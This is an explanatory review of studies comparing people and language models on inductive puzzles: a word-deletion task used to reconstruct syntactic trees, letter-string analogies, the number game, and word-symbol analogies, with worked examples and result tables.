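A single answer to John's puzzle reveals at most one phrase, so to test whether solvers represent the whole sentence as a tree, Liu and colleagues paired the same test sentence with many different demonstrations and assembled a tree from the strings that solvers removed.

Their argument starts from the finding that solvers prefer to remove complete phrases, which suggests that solvers represent phrases. The phrases they remove from one sentence fit together into a tree, which suggests that they represent the tree. The tree also predicts their answers, which suggests that they use it. Each inference can fail even if the one before it holds.

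### Building a tree from deletions

The demonstrations have to vary because each one can lead solvers to delete a different part of the test sentence. A solver may delete one string after seeing John drop the subject of "Corporate bonds were unchanged" and another after seeing him drop the object of "He softened the talk about a recession".

ChatGPT received 60 newspaper sentences in each language, with 354 demonstrations for every English sentence and 833 for every Chinese one. Liu and colleagues used up to ten demonstrations of each combination of phrase type and parent type in the treebanks (56 combinations in English and 141 in Chinese). People received 12 of the 60 sentences, with 100 demonstrations for each. Each participant saw three of the 100, and after exclusions about 84 answers per sentence remained in English and 90 in Chinese.

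Liu and colleagues explain the method with the sentence "John found the cat" and made-up numbers. Suppose that in 1,000 puzzles solvers remove "the cat" 530 times, "found the cat" 440 times and "John found" 30 times. A binary tree, in which every phrase has exactly two parts, can group four words in five ways:

| Tree | Deleted strings that it contains | Explained ratio |
|---|---|---|
| [John [found [the cat]]] | the cat, found the cat | 0.97 |
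| [[John found] [the cat]] | the cat, John found | 0.56 |
| [John [[found the] cat]] | found the cat | 0.44 |
| [[[John found] the] cat] | John found | 0.03 |
|  cat] | none | 0 |

The explained ratio is the share of deletions that match a node in the tree, so the top tree scores (530 + 440)/1,000.

Checking every tree takes too long for longer sentences, since eight words allow 429 binary trees and fifteen words about 2.7 million. The CKY algorithm, named after John Cocke, Tadao Kasami and Daniel Younger, finds the best tree by solving short strings first and reusing the results. If p(i, j) is the share of deletions that removed exactly the words from i to j, the best score for that string is

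$$\text{best}(i,j) = p(i,j) + \max_{i \le k < j}\big[\text{best}(i,k) + \text{best}(k+1,j)\big]$$

For "found the cat", splitting after "found" gives 0.53, because solvers often removed "the cat". Splitting after "the" gives 0. The algorithm keeps the better split and adds 0.44 for "found the cat" itself, for a total of 0.97. The three ways of splitting the whole sentence score 0.97, 0.56 and 0.03, so the algorithm chooses the highest, which is the split after "John".

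A reviewer with a background in parsing wanted Liu and colleagues to multiply the shares, like probabilities, instead of adding them. The team tried four ways of combining the shares and reports in the *Peer Review File* that three gave similar trees. In the example, multiplying gives 0.44 × 0.53 = 0.23 for the top tree and 0.03 × 0.53 = 0.02 for the runner-up, so the same tree still scores highest. The team kept addition because the sum is easy to read as the share of answers that the tree accounts for.

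### Results, and the comparison with random trees

For both people and ChatGPT, the best trees accounted for about 80 per cent of the deletions. Liu and colleagues later ran the experiment with 34 Chinese-English bilinguals and got almost the same figure.

To compare the reconstructed trees with the treebank's, they used the F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2O}{L + D}$$

Here L is the number of constituents in the linguists' tree, D the number in the deletion-based tree, and O the number that appear in both. Liu and colleagues first converted the treebank's trees to binary ones. Two binary trees of the same sentence have the same number of constituents, so F1 is the share of constituents they have in common. The top two trees in the table share "the cat" and the whole sentence but differ in their third constituent, which gives an F1 of 0.67 (or 0.5 if the whole sentence doesn't count).

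F1 was above chance for people and for ChatGPT in both languages (p < 0.001). In a 2025 conference abstract, Liu and colleagues describe the reconstructed trees as partly consistent with linguists' trees.

Liu and colleagues also compared the shapes of the trees in the two languages using a balance factor, which is the total number of nodes on the right-hand side of every split divided by the total on the left-hand side. It is 3 for [John [found [the cat]]] and 1 for [[John found] [the cat]]. The factor was higher in English than in Chinese, both for the linguists' trees and for the trees from people's and ChatGPT's deletions.

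CKY finds the best-fitting binary tree for any set of deleted strings, even random ones. Because it chooses the tree after seeing the deletions, the explained ratio is always somewhat inflated. Liu and colleagues therefore built random trees for comparison. A program removed as many random strings from each test sentence as the solvers had removed, CKY built the best tree from them, and the program repeated this 1,000 times. The explained ratio for the random trees is inflated in the same way, so the result shows that the solvers' deletions fit inside one another better than arbitrary strings do.

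However, deletions can all fit one tree for reasons unrelated to grammar. A solver who always deletes words from the end of a sentence, varying only how many, would remove "cat", "the cat" or "found the cat" from "John found the cat". Each string lies inside the next, so one tree contains them all and the solver's explained ratio would be 1.00, higher than people's 0.80.

English sentences also help this solver on F1, a stricter measure. His tree for "The old man looked at the broken window" splits off one word at a time from the left. A binary version of the usual tree has seven nodes of two or more words, and his tree contains five of them, missing only "the old man" and "old man", so his F1 is 0.71. A tree drawn at random from the 429 possible binary trees would score 0.33 on average, so a solver who knows nothing about phrases can score well above chance.

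Liu and colleagues compared the solvers' trees with random trees and with the treebank's trees, but not with purely right-branching trees, which always split off the leftmost word. For English, right-branching trees would be a much tougher baseline than random ones.

### Do the controls rule out leaving off the end?

Some of the study's results count against this solver. He would produce the same right-branching trees in both languages, but the balance factor was lower in Chinese. The results on the ambiguous sentences containing "with" also count against him. Their demonstrations always drop the last two words, as when "The programmer wrote the code" becomes "The programmer wrote". If he did the same to the 36 test sentences listed in *Active use of latent tree-structured sentence representation*, he would remove a complete phrase from only 26 of them, a rate of 0.72. One of his wrong answers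 would be "Queen Elizabeth II ate the cake with a". Native speakers scored 0.95 and ChatGPT 0.99.

The longer sentences with "of" do not help answer this question. Always dropping the last two words, such as "this morning" or "looked odd", removes a complete phrase from all 24 of them. Always dropping the fourth and fifth words, which is where John's missing words are in every demonstration of this type, does too. Either habit would score 1.00, while native speakers scored 0.76.

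The lower balance factor in Chinese could also come from solvers copying the position of John's deletion, removing words near the start when John did and near the end when John did. The demonstrations came from treebank sentences in the same language as the test sentence. Chinese puts most modifiers before the noun, so its phrases are probably spread differently across the sentence. Copying positions could therefore produce trees with different shapes in the two languages.

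This possibility would be easy to check with a program that copies the position and length of each of John's deletions onto the same 60 test sentences and passes the resulting strings to CKY. If its trees had an F1 close to that of the trees built from people's deletions, the reconstruction would add little to the simpler finding that solvers prefer phrases. People would probably do better, since they rarely remove several words that don't form a phrase, but nobody knows by how much.

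### One phrase or a whole tree?

In a comment on the Language Log post *LLMs and tree-structuring*, magni objected that recognizing a single constituent is not the same as representing the whole sentence as a nested tree. The reconstruction partly answers this by combining many deletions from one sentence, but for people it also combines many participants. If half of them saw "the cat" as a unit and never considered "found the cat", while the other half did the opposite, their pooled deletions would form a nested tree that nobody has in mind. Each participant answered three puzzles about each sentence, so the existing data could show whether the same person removes "the cat" after one demonstration and "found the cat" after another.

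With ChatGPT, one model gave all the answers, but each answer still required only one phrase, and the model could have worked out each phrase separately. If representing a sentence as a tree means that ChatGPT's answers look as though they come from a single tree, an explained ratio of 80 per cent is decent evidence. But deletions can't show that the model computes the whole tree whenever it reads a sentence.

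The deletions may also leave parts of a tree undetermined. If solvers removed only "the window" and "at the window" from "The old man looked at the window", fourteen different binary trees would be consistent with both deletions. Only one matches the usual analysis, with "the old man" on one side and "looked at the window" on the other. CKY would still return one of the fourteen, and which one would depend on how the program breaks ties. Reporting how many deletions support each node would show how much of a tree comes from the solvers.

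The preference for the parent-category rule in English is arguably better evidence of nesting. To drop "at the window" because it sits directly inside a verb phrase, a solver has to recognize both that phrase and the verb phrase containing it. But a solver who stops after the verb gives the same answer.

Liu and colleagues also broadened their claim during the review. The preprint's title refers to constituents, while the published title refers to tree structure. They explain in the *Peer Review File* that they see phrase trees and dependency trees, which link individual words, as two forms of the same kind of representation, and they contrast both with a representation that records only word order. The broader claim is easier to defend, since a phrase usually corresponds to a cluster of linked words, but it also means that the deletions don't favour one theory of grammar over another.

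### Familiar strings

Removing whole phrases may require less grammar than it seems to. Mark Liberman's counts of neighbouring words correctly group "sickle cell" in "sickle cell anemia" without any notion of a phrase. On Language Log, he writes that algorithms have made use of this for 70 years or more, and that Liu and colleagues mostly ignore it. He quotes a manuscript by the linguists Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald, who trace the idea to Zellig Harris. In 1955 Harris described a procedure for finding the boundaries between units of meaning from how predictable each sound is after the ones before it.

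In its simplest form, the explanation doesn't work for John's puzzle. Liberman's eight examples, such as "small intestinal activity" and "monkey temporal lobe", contain only nouns and adjectives, but small grammatical words behave differently. "At the" is one of the most common pairs in English, far more common than "the window", so a solver who went by raw counts would treat it as the closest unit in the sentence and might answer "The old man looked window". People rarely remove strings like that. Liberman notes that realistic applications should use larger contexts than neighbouring pairs.

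But the more context such a program takes into account, the less it differs from one that has learned about phrases. Liberman argues that text contains phrase structure because people arrange their words in phrases. If so, statistics are a way of learning the structure, and the two don't compete as explanations. The competing explanation is that the learner knows which particular strings are familiar but can't extend this knowledge to new ones. The nonsense sentences were meant to rule this out, but they kept familiar verb-preposition pairs.

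Some evidence suggests that models learn more than which words occur together. *The Structural Sources of Verb Meanings Revisited* found that sentence structure contributed more than co-occurrence to a language model's representations of verbs. The paper leaves open whether people and models use the same learning mechanism. It supports the preference for phrases only indirectly, because it examines what models learn about the meaning of verbs, not where they place phrase boundaries.

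Jerry Packard, commenting on Liberman's post, accepted that statistics are enough for phrases but doubted that they are enough for agreement or for working out what a pronoun refers to. Liberman replied that many statistical approaches to these problems exist. Agreement and pronoun reference depend on relations between distant parts of a sentence, so they are a more direct test of the whole tree than deletion is.

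### What counts as using the tree

The reviewer with expertise in language models asked why Liu and colleagues called the task "active language use". People don't normally guess which words a stranger would delete from a sentence, and the puzzle asks them to reflect on language rather than use it to communicate. Liu and colleagues replied that by active use they meant that the representation directly influences behaviour, whereas a representation that researchers can detect in a brain or a model may have no effect on behaviour.

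They changed "active language use" to "actively contribute to behavior" in the text, though the title still begins with "Active use". The narrower wording is reasonable, because something that groups words into phrases does affect the answers. But people may analyse a sentence more carefully when solving a puzzle about it than when hearing it in conversation, just as most people can count the syllables in a word but rarely do.

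For people, a task about meaning provides better evidence. *Hierarchy in language interpretation* (Coopmans, De Hoop and colleagues, 2022) tested how people understand phrases such as "second blue ball" when looking at a row of balls in mixed colours. If "second" applies to "blue ball" as a unit, the phrase picks out the second of the blue balls, wherever it is in the row. If each word applies separately, it picks out a ball that is both blue and second in the row. When the first two balls are blue, both readings pick out the same ball, but when the second ball is red, only the first reading can pick out a ball. In two experiments, people followed the nested structure and not the order of the words.

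Coopmans and colleagues also trained a neural network on the task. It reproduced the nested reading when its training examples clearly required it, but strongly favoured the reading based on order when the examples fitted both. The network was small and had no experience of text, so it is weak evidence about ChatGPT. The task would be easy to give to a current model, and it doesn't require grammatical terms or a strange character like John.

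### Annotated text and school grammar

ChatGPT might also prefer phrases because they were already labeled in its training data. Reviewers raised more than one way this could have happened. The newspaper sentences are widely available, so ChatGPT may have been trained on them. Its training data may also have included the treebank's trees, or articles in which linguists label phrases. One reviewer pointed out that scientific articles make up a large part of the text on which Google DeepMind trained Gopher, an earlier language model. OpenAI has not published ChatGPT's training data, so nobody outside the company can check.

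It probably matters least whether ChatGPT had read a sentence before, since ordinary text doesn't include John's answers. Memorized trees would matter more, but the results show little sign of them. ChatGPT agreed with the treebank on 62 per cent of English puzzles with newspaper sentences and 87 per cent of those with matched sentences, which Liu and colleagues wrote themselves. The newspaper sentences are harder, so this doesn't rule out memorization, but any help from the treebank was not enough to make up for the difficulty.

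The hardest explanation to rule out is that ChatGPT got its general knowledge of grammar from annotated text. Against this, Liu and colleagues pointed to the nonsense sentences, which ChatGPT can't have seen, and to its tendency to keep pairs like "looked at" together, which treebank labels don't explain. In the second round of review, the reviewer with expertise in language models accepted neither as proof and said partial memorization was still possible. A model that had learned from labelled examples what a noun phrase is could recognize one in a nonsense sentence, and the tendency to keep such pairs together shows only that annotations are not the whole explanation.

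The preprint, code and lists of matched sentences are now public, so newer models may have been trained on the story about John and an explanation of which answers count as phrases. Anyone who repeats the experiment should write a new story and new sentences.

People have a comparable source of grammatical knowledge in school, and the flat constituent rate over the 24 puzzles can't rule out its influence. The bilinguals' results give this objection some support. They had learned English as a second language, yet their reconstructed trees had a slightly higher F1 than those of native speakers and ChatGPT, possibly because they had been taught grammar in class. Liu and colleagues suggest in the preprint that the task would suit children because it uses no technical terms. Testing children who have not yet had grammar lessons would be a good check, provided that they could hear the puzzles and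 answer aloud.

### ChatGPT's explicit parses

The reviewer with a background in parsing noted that ChatGPT can write out treebank-style brackets when asked, and suggested comparing them with its deletions. If ChatGPT solved John's puzzle by applying grammar learned from annotated text, the trees it writes out should predict which words it removes.

Liu and colleagues asked ChatGPT to parse the test sentences, with either one or five worked examples in the prompt. The resulting trees matched the treebank about as well as the deletion-based trees did, but they explained the deletions significantly worse.

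The trees reconstructed from ChatGPT's deletions were bound to account for those deletions at least as well as its explicit parses did, because CKY chooses the tree that accounts for the most deletions. The comparison with people's deletions is more informative because neither kind of tree was built from them, and the reconstructed trees did better on these too. But the reconstructed trees come from the same puzzle that people solved, so they may share habits that the puzzle encourages, such as leaving off the end of a sentence, which an explicit parse would not pick up.

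Liu and colleagues also checked whether ChatGPT had trouble with the same sentences in both tasks. They compared the F1 scores of the two kinds of tree, sentence by sentence, controlling for tree depth, the distance between linked words and how well a standard parser did. The scores were not strongly correlated. Even without these controls, the correlation was below 0.422 in every condition. They conclude that parsing a sentence on request and picking out phrases in John's puzzle are separate abilities.

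This is the best evidence in the study that ChatGPT doesn't simply recall treebank grammar and apply it, but imprecise measurements weaken it. An F1 score for a single short sentence depends on a few nodes, and noise in either score lowers the correlation between the two. Asking for each parse several times, with different examples in the prompt, would show how much of the mismatch is noise.

### Trees inside models

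Another approach is to look for the tree in the model's activations, the numbers that it computes while it processes a sentence. Researchers do this with a probe, a small program that they train to read a property such as grammatical structure from the activations. Liu and colleagues cite the work of John Hewitt and Christopher Manning, who in 2019 recovered dependency trees in this way. Their probe looks for a matrix B that makes the distance between two words' activations, h, match the number of links between the words in the tree:

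$$\lVert B(h_i - h_j) \rVert^2 \approx \text{number of links between words } i \text{ and } j$$

In the dependency tree of "The old man looked at the window", "old" is one link from "man" and two from "looked". If a single matrix can transform the activations so that the distances between words match their distances in the tree, even for new sentences, the activations contain information about the tree.

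Probes can also pick up a structure that depends on particular words. *Finding structure during incremental speech comprehension* (2024) extracted measures of structure from BERT, an earlier language model from Google, at several points in a sentence and evaluated them against people's responses. A standard tree gives "found" and "walked" the same depth whenever they occupy the same place in the same structure, and the researchers wanted something more flexible. After "The dog found in the park", a reader expects another verb, since something else found the dog. After "The dog walked in the park", the sentence may be over. A model's activations can reflect this difference before the sentence ends.

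Liu and colleagues object to probes because information can be present in activations without the model using it. The deletion puzzle has the opposite weakness, since it shows that something influences the answers but doesn't identify what, and the reconstruction adds the tree afterwards.

An experiment that combines the two could give stronger evidence than either alone. Researchers could train a probe on an open model, then alter the activations so that the probe reads a different tree, for example one in which "with a scar" belongs to the verb instead of "the rat". If John's answer changed to match the altered tree, the model would be using the structure the probe found. If the answer stayed the same, the probe might have found something the model does not use. This test is possible with Llama 3, one of the models in the deletion study, because its parameters are public, but not with ChatGPT.

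Comparisons with brain activity are less favourable to models. In *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations of sentence meaning*, Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2026) scanned 30 people while each read 108 sentences that separated the effects of sentence structure from those of word meaning. They measured how similar the sentences were to one another in brain activity, and compared the results with the similarities in eight transformers and eleven other models. The transformers matched the brain activity significantly less well than models that explicitly encode the relations between words.

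This is compatible with the deletion results, because a model could recognize "the window" as a phrase and still give structure too little weight when it represents the meaning of a whole sentence. Koo and Kim found that three older models failed to reproduce people's reading patterns on long-distance questions, and concluded that the models were relying on shallow statistical cues. Both results suggest that ChatGPT's success on John's puzzle is weak evidence of how much structure a model uses elsewhere.

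### Phrases in human prediction

People's use of phrases also shows up when they simply listen. Zou, Poeppel and Ding (2025), in *Chunking Constrains Prediction during Language Comprehension*, studied how the brain predicts the next morpheme, the smallest unit of meaning. The standard measure of how unexpected it is, given the words before it, is surprisal:

$$\text{surprisal} = -\log_2 P(\text{next item} \mid \text{context})$$

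An item with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/8 has 3 bits. In three experiments, Zou and colleagues measured the magnetic fields that brain activity produces and tested how strongly the response depended on surprisal. The dependence was significantly stronger for morphemes inside a phrase than for those just after a phrase boundary. How certain the boundary was also affected the result. They then confirmed the findings in recordings made with electrodes on the surface of the brain as people listened to English stories.

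So people seem to predict more precisely within a phrase than across its edge. But a language model can use any earlier word in its prompt to predict the next one, even when a phrase has just ended. Nai Ding led the deletion study and is also an author of this one, so the two are not entirely independent, but their methods have little in common.

Memory is another possible reason for the difference. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) notes that better next-word prediction at first makes a model match human reading times better, but that large models may draw on far more memory than people have when predicting. If people forget the exact words of a phrase once it is complete, their predictions would weaken at the boundary, but they would still have to notice where the phrase ended. The result is therefore evidence that people use phrases in comprehension,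 but a flat row of phrases would produce it just as well as a nested tree.

Yngwie Nielsen and Morten Christiansen go further and question whether people need the nesting. Their paper, *Evidence for the representation of non-hierarchical structures in language*, appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in January 2026, four months after the deletion study appeared there. It uses structural priming, the tendency to process a structure faster after meeting a similar one. Priming also occurred for three-word sequences such as "he hears a", which follow a common pattern of pronoun, verb and determiner but don't form a phrase. In remarks published by SciTechDaily, Christiansen suggests that flatter structure might be enough to account for language use in general.

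The priming results show that people store some patterns that cut across phrase boundaries. They don't show that people lack phrases or trees, because someone could easily have those as well as the patterns. Explaining "second blue ball" with flat patterns alone would be harder.

John's puzzle could hardly have detected such patterns, because he always drops a complete phrase. Suppose he shortened "She found a coin" to "coin", dropping a pronoun, a verb and a determiner. If people then shortened "He hears a strange sound" to "strange sound", they would have copied a deletion that isn't a phrase. But when a reviewer asked about demonstrations like this, Liu and colleagues predicted that solvers would learn to keep a phrase, and "strange sound" is close enough to a phrase to fit that prediction too. In a better example, neither the deleted words nor the remaining words would form a phrase,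 as when "She found a coin yesterday" becomes "coin yesterday".

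## Do people and models agree on tasks outside grammar?

Language models learn mostly from sentences, so John's puzzle tests them with familiar material. If people and models share a general way of guessing rules, and not only habits of language, they should also agree on puzzles about letters, numbers and lists. Some of these puzzles give one example, as John's does, but others give more, and agreement on those is weaker evidence of a shared bias.

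### Letter strings

If abc changes to abd, what does ijk change to? The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter introduced letter-string puzzles in the 1980s to study analogy with almost no background knowledge. At least three simple rules fit the example:

| Rule | What ijk becomes |
|---|---|
| Replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet | ijl |
| Replace the last letter with d | ijd |
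| Replace every c with d | ijk |

People mostly answer ijl. All three rules always turn abc into abd, so the example doesn't favor any of them and the preference comes from the solver, as in John's puzzle.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared people with GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, on letter strings and several other kinds of analogy. Each letter puzzle gave one example of a change, and GPT-3 saw no solved puzzles beforehand. GPT-3 matched or beat people in most settings. The researchers concluded that an ability to solve analogies had emerged from its training.

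However, GPT-3's training data must have contained the alphabet in its usual order many times. Two pairs of researchers, Damian Hodel and Jevin West, and Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell, therefore ran tests with shuffled alphabets. Suppose the prompt gives an order that begins x, y, l, k, w, b, f, z, t, n. If xylk changes to xylw, then bfzt should change to bfzn, even though u normally follows t. Lewis and Mitchell tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alongside 136 people. The people did significantly better than any of the models, and the models did significantly worse once the alphabet changed, according to the review *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026).

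Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the models had trouble with counting, not analogy. To find the letter after t in a shuffled alphabet, a solver has to locate t in a list, and language models were known to be poor at that. When they let GPT-4 write and run code during the task, it chose to use the code to look up letters' positions. GPT-4 did about as well as people with code, but significantly worse without it.

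GPT-4 with code differed from GPT-4 alone in more than the ability to count. The prompt for GPT-4 alone asked for only the answer, while GPT-4 with code usually wrote out its reasoning at length. The randomness settings also differed. When GPT-4 with code refused to answer because the pattern was too uncertain, Webb and colleagues reran the puzzle until it answered. These refusals were fairly reasonable, since many rules fit one example. Some of the improvement may have come from writing out the reasoning. That would still support the claim that GPT-4 could solve the analogies, but it would weaken the claim that only counting had held it back.

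Lewis and Mitchell objected to the counting defence on other grounds, arguing in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) that it "violates the spirit of the letter-string domain". Hofstadter's puzzles were meant to reveal general mechanisms of analogy, so a solver who subtracts one letter's index from another's has turned the puzzle into arithmetic. This objection concerns how a solver reaches the answer, and doesn't show that GPT-4 had inferred the wrong rule.

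### What the errors in letter strings reveal

Wrong answers are more useful than right ones for comparing inductive biases. In an example from Webb and colleagues that uses the same shuffled alphabet, xklyw changes to xylkw, and the solver has to change hrqaj in the same way. The intended rule is to sort the letters into that alphabet's order, which gives jrqah. But the change also fits the rule "swap the second and fourth letters", so a solver who answers haqrj has not made a reasoning mistake.

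Of the 50 wrong answers that GPT-4 with code gave, 23 (46 per cent) followed a valid alternative rule of this sort. In Lewis and Mitchell's data, 39 per cent of people's errors did. Webb and colleagues regard this as a sign that the model's errors are humanlike. However, the two figures come from different sets of puzzles, and people and the model could have similar percentages while following different alternative rules.

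GPT-4 with code failed all 20 puzzles in which the intended rule was to repair a sequence by replacing the letter that was out of order. In 16 of them, its answer followed a different rule that was also a valid reading of the example.

Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave the same kinds of puzzles to five newer models, 1,200 to each, with one example per puzzle. In the harder half, the example used steps of two places in the shuffled alphabet instead of one. The table also includes results for GPT-4 with code, calculated from its errors on 120 puzzles, and the one human figure that Long and colleagues cite from the earlier study.

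| Solver | Steps of one place | Steps of two places |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |
| GPT-4 with code | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| People | – | 51.5% |

The best models now solve shuffled-alphabet puzzles far more reliably than people do. Of the five newer models, only GLM-5.3 falls below the human figure. But high accuracy limits how often a model's answers can match people's. People give the intended answer 51.5 per cent of the time and GPT-5.4 gives it 97.3 per cent of the time, so their answers to the harder puzzles can match in at most about 54 per cent of cases. GPT-4 with code was closer to people on this measure because it got half of the puzzles wrong.

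Several models still do worst at repairing sequences. On the harder puzzles, Qwen3.8-27B scored 3 per cent on these repairs, GLM-5.3 7 per cent and Kimi-K3 48 per cent. Long and colleagues suggest that ordering errors may be hard to find and repair, but add that accuracy alone can't establish the cause. Most of GPT-4's answers to these puzzles had followed another valid rule, so the low scores may partly reflect a different choice of rule. Checking these models' answers against the other valid rules would show how much.

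### Children and unfamiliar alphabets

Adults may do well at letter strings because they have had decades of practice with puzzles. Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, therefore tested 42 children aged 7 to 9, 62 adults and four language models. Every puzzle had one example, such as "ab changes to ac, so what does gh change to?" There were five puzzles with the Latin alphabet, five with Greek letters and five with an invented alphabet of keyboard symbols, whose order everybody could see. These are the average shares of expected answers:

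| Solver | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Children | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.14 |

Children did no worse with symbols than with letters, whereas all four models did much worse with symbols. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 did better than the children with the Latin alphabet, but every model did worse than the children with symbols.

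The models also used literal rules, in 5 per cent (Claude 3.5) to 21 per cent (Gemma 2) of their answers, but neither the adults nor the children did. If ab becomes ac, for example, the literal rule is "replace the last letter with c", which turns gh into gc.

This apparent difference in inductive bias may instead come from models copying a letter when they couldn't work out which symbol came next. The models' instructions included a worked example that people did not receive: if a changes to b, then j changes to k. The literal rule would have changed j to b, so the models used that rule after seeing evidence against it. Stevenson and colleagues report the literal answers for all three alphabets together. If these answers were concentrated in the symbol puzzles, copying was probably a fallback, but if they were just as common with Latin letters, it was more likely a real preference.

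Stevenson and colleagues also asked the models directly which letter or symbol came before or after another. Claude 3.5 did well in all three alphabets, even though its analogy scores fell from 0.68 to 0.46. This is evidence that, at least for that model, looking up positions was not the only obstacle. But the models had to answer the analogy puzzles in at most ten tokens (short pieces of text), which left no room to work through the steps. GPT-5.4's results with shuffled letters suggest that a current model with time to reason would also do much better on the symbols.

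### The number game

In the number game, the learner sees one or more numbers that belong to a hidden concept and judges which other numbers from 1 to 100 also belong. The concept might be a rule, such as "multiples of five", or a range, such as "numbers between 8 and 12". Bazigaran and Sohn compared answers from o1-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons before answering, with published human answers for 255 sets of one to four numbers.

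After seeing a single number, people tended to accept both numbers close to it and numbers that shared an obvious property with it, such as other multiples of five. The model mostly accepted only the example itself.

The Bayesian model that Bazigaran and Sohn used as a yardstick predicts people's mixture. It follows the size principle, the preference for narrower concepts, so a concept with |h| members gives n examples a probability of

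$$P(X \mid h) = \frac{1}{|h|^n}$$

if all the examples belong to it, and 0 otherwise. To decide whether a new number y belongs, the model adds up the posterior probabilities of all the concepts that contain it:

$$P(y \mid X) = \sum_{h \,\ni\, y} P(h \mid X)$$

Suppose that the example is 10, and that a learner considers only six concepts, with invented priors:

| Concept | Prior | Members | Probability of drawing 10 | Posterior |
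|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only 10 | 0.02 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 8 to 12 | 0.20 | 5 | 1/5 | 0.40 |
| Multiples of 10 | 0.30 | 10 | 1/10 | 0.30 |
| Multiples of 5 | 0.12 | 20 | 1/20 | 0.06 |
| Even numbers | 0.20 | 50 | 1/50 | 0.04 |
| Odd numbers | 0.16 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The number 11 belongs only to the range, so its probability is 0.40. 20 belongs to three of the rules, whose posteriors also add up to 0.40. The learner is as likely to accept a near neighbour as a distant multiple, much as people are. If the examples were 10, 20 and 30, the first two concepts would be ruled out, the size principle would apply three times, and "multiples of 10" would have a posterior of 0.95. In the experiment, o1-mini, people and the Bayesian model all gave mainly rule-like answers when shown three numbers. All three also found a common rule from just two numbers far apart, 70 and 15.

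Bazigaran and Sohn's model covers many more concepts, including every possible range from 1 to 100, and has a setting for how much of the prior belongs to rules as opposed to ranges. The setting that best fitted people was 0.9, and the one that best fitted o1-mini was 1, which leaves no room for ranges at all. They also removed parts of the model to see which ones mattered. The figures measure how far the model's predictions were from the actual answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, so lower is better:

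| Version of the Bayesian model | People | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, rules and ranges weighted equally | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Complete, with the best-fitting settings | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Without the size principle | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Uses only the most probable concept | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Ignores the priors and uses only the concept with the highest likelihood | 0.66 | 0.42 |

The last version fits o1-mini best because, as the table of concepts for the number 10 shows, "only 10" gives the example a probability of 1, higher than any other concept does. A learner who ignores priors will therefore always choose only the number it has seen. The same version fits people worst. Removing the size principle hardly changes the fit to people, which agrees with Fernbach's finding that people follow the principle inconsistently.

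o1-mini's answers don't establish that it considers only one concept at a time, because it had to answer yes or no to each number. In the worked example, every number other than 10 has a probability below a half, so a learner that had the Bayesian model's beliefs but said yes only when yes was more likely than no would accept just 10. The human data avoid this problem because they average the answers of at least nine people, who may set different thresholds. But averaging could also create the mixture of nearby numbers and multiples, if some people thought only of nearby numbers and others only of multiples. Asking people and models for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers would make the comparison fairer.

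Bazigaran and Sohn also tested other models, but none matched people more closely. DeepSeek-V3 mostly failed to generalize beyond the numbers it had seen. GPT-4o-mini generalized a little and showed some signs of several concepts. Llama 3 8B, at its least random setting, often accepted nearly every number or none at all. All of these models are from 2024 or early 2025, so the results may not hold for a model like GPT-5.4.

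### Words paired with symbols

Letters and numbers have little meaning of their own. In *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning*, Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues (2024) used puzzles that pair words with symbols to test whether solvers use the words' meanings. In one puzzle, "square" goes with C C C, "rectangle" with c c c and "circle" with C C, and the solver has to say what goes with "oval". The answer is c c, because an oval is to a circle as a rectangle is to a square. Each puzzle has three examples, and solvers answered four puzzles in a row and saw the right answer after each, so they had much more to learn from than John's one sentence.

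On the basic puzzles, none of the three strongest models (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B) did significantly worse than people. With only 18 people in this condition, a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed. The models and people reacted differently when Musker and colleagues changed the puzzles:

| Change | People | Strongest models |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant pair added ("pillow" goes with A P) | about 0.25 lower | about 0.25 lower |
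| The same pairs in a scrambled order | no clear change | significantly lower than people |
| Unrelated words ("banana", "fireplace", "bean", "plug") | about 0.15 lower | Claude 3 about 0.5 lower, GPT-4 about 0.6 lower |

An irrelevant pair therefore distracted people and models equally, but irrelevant words distracted the models far more. When Musker and colleagues removed the words and left only the symbols, GPT-4 and people both completed the pattern about 90 per cent of the time. People usually still used the rule in the symbols when meaningless words appeared beside them, but GPT-4 didn't. That result is based on 14 people, who answered four puzzles each.

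Misleading words lowered people's scores when the first three words formed a sensible pattern and only the last one broke it, as in "square", "rectangle", "circle" and "lime". People scored about half a point lower on these puzzles than on puzzles without words. They seem to judge whether the words matter from the ones they have seen so far, which is reasonable.

In a second experiment by Musker and colleagues, words were paired with symbols that depended on properties of the things named. For example, seven animals might each be paired with one symbol per leg, using asterisks for mammals and exclamation marks for the rest, and the solver had to supply the symbols for "human". The examples they print contain five to seven pairs each. Claude 3 did not differ significantly from people in any of the four conditions. GPT-4 matched or beat people when the symbols depended only on categories, but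 did significantly worse when it had to produce a particular number of them. This fits Webb and colleagues' view that GPT-4 was bad at counting.

### Lists and logical rules

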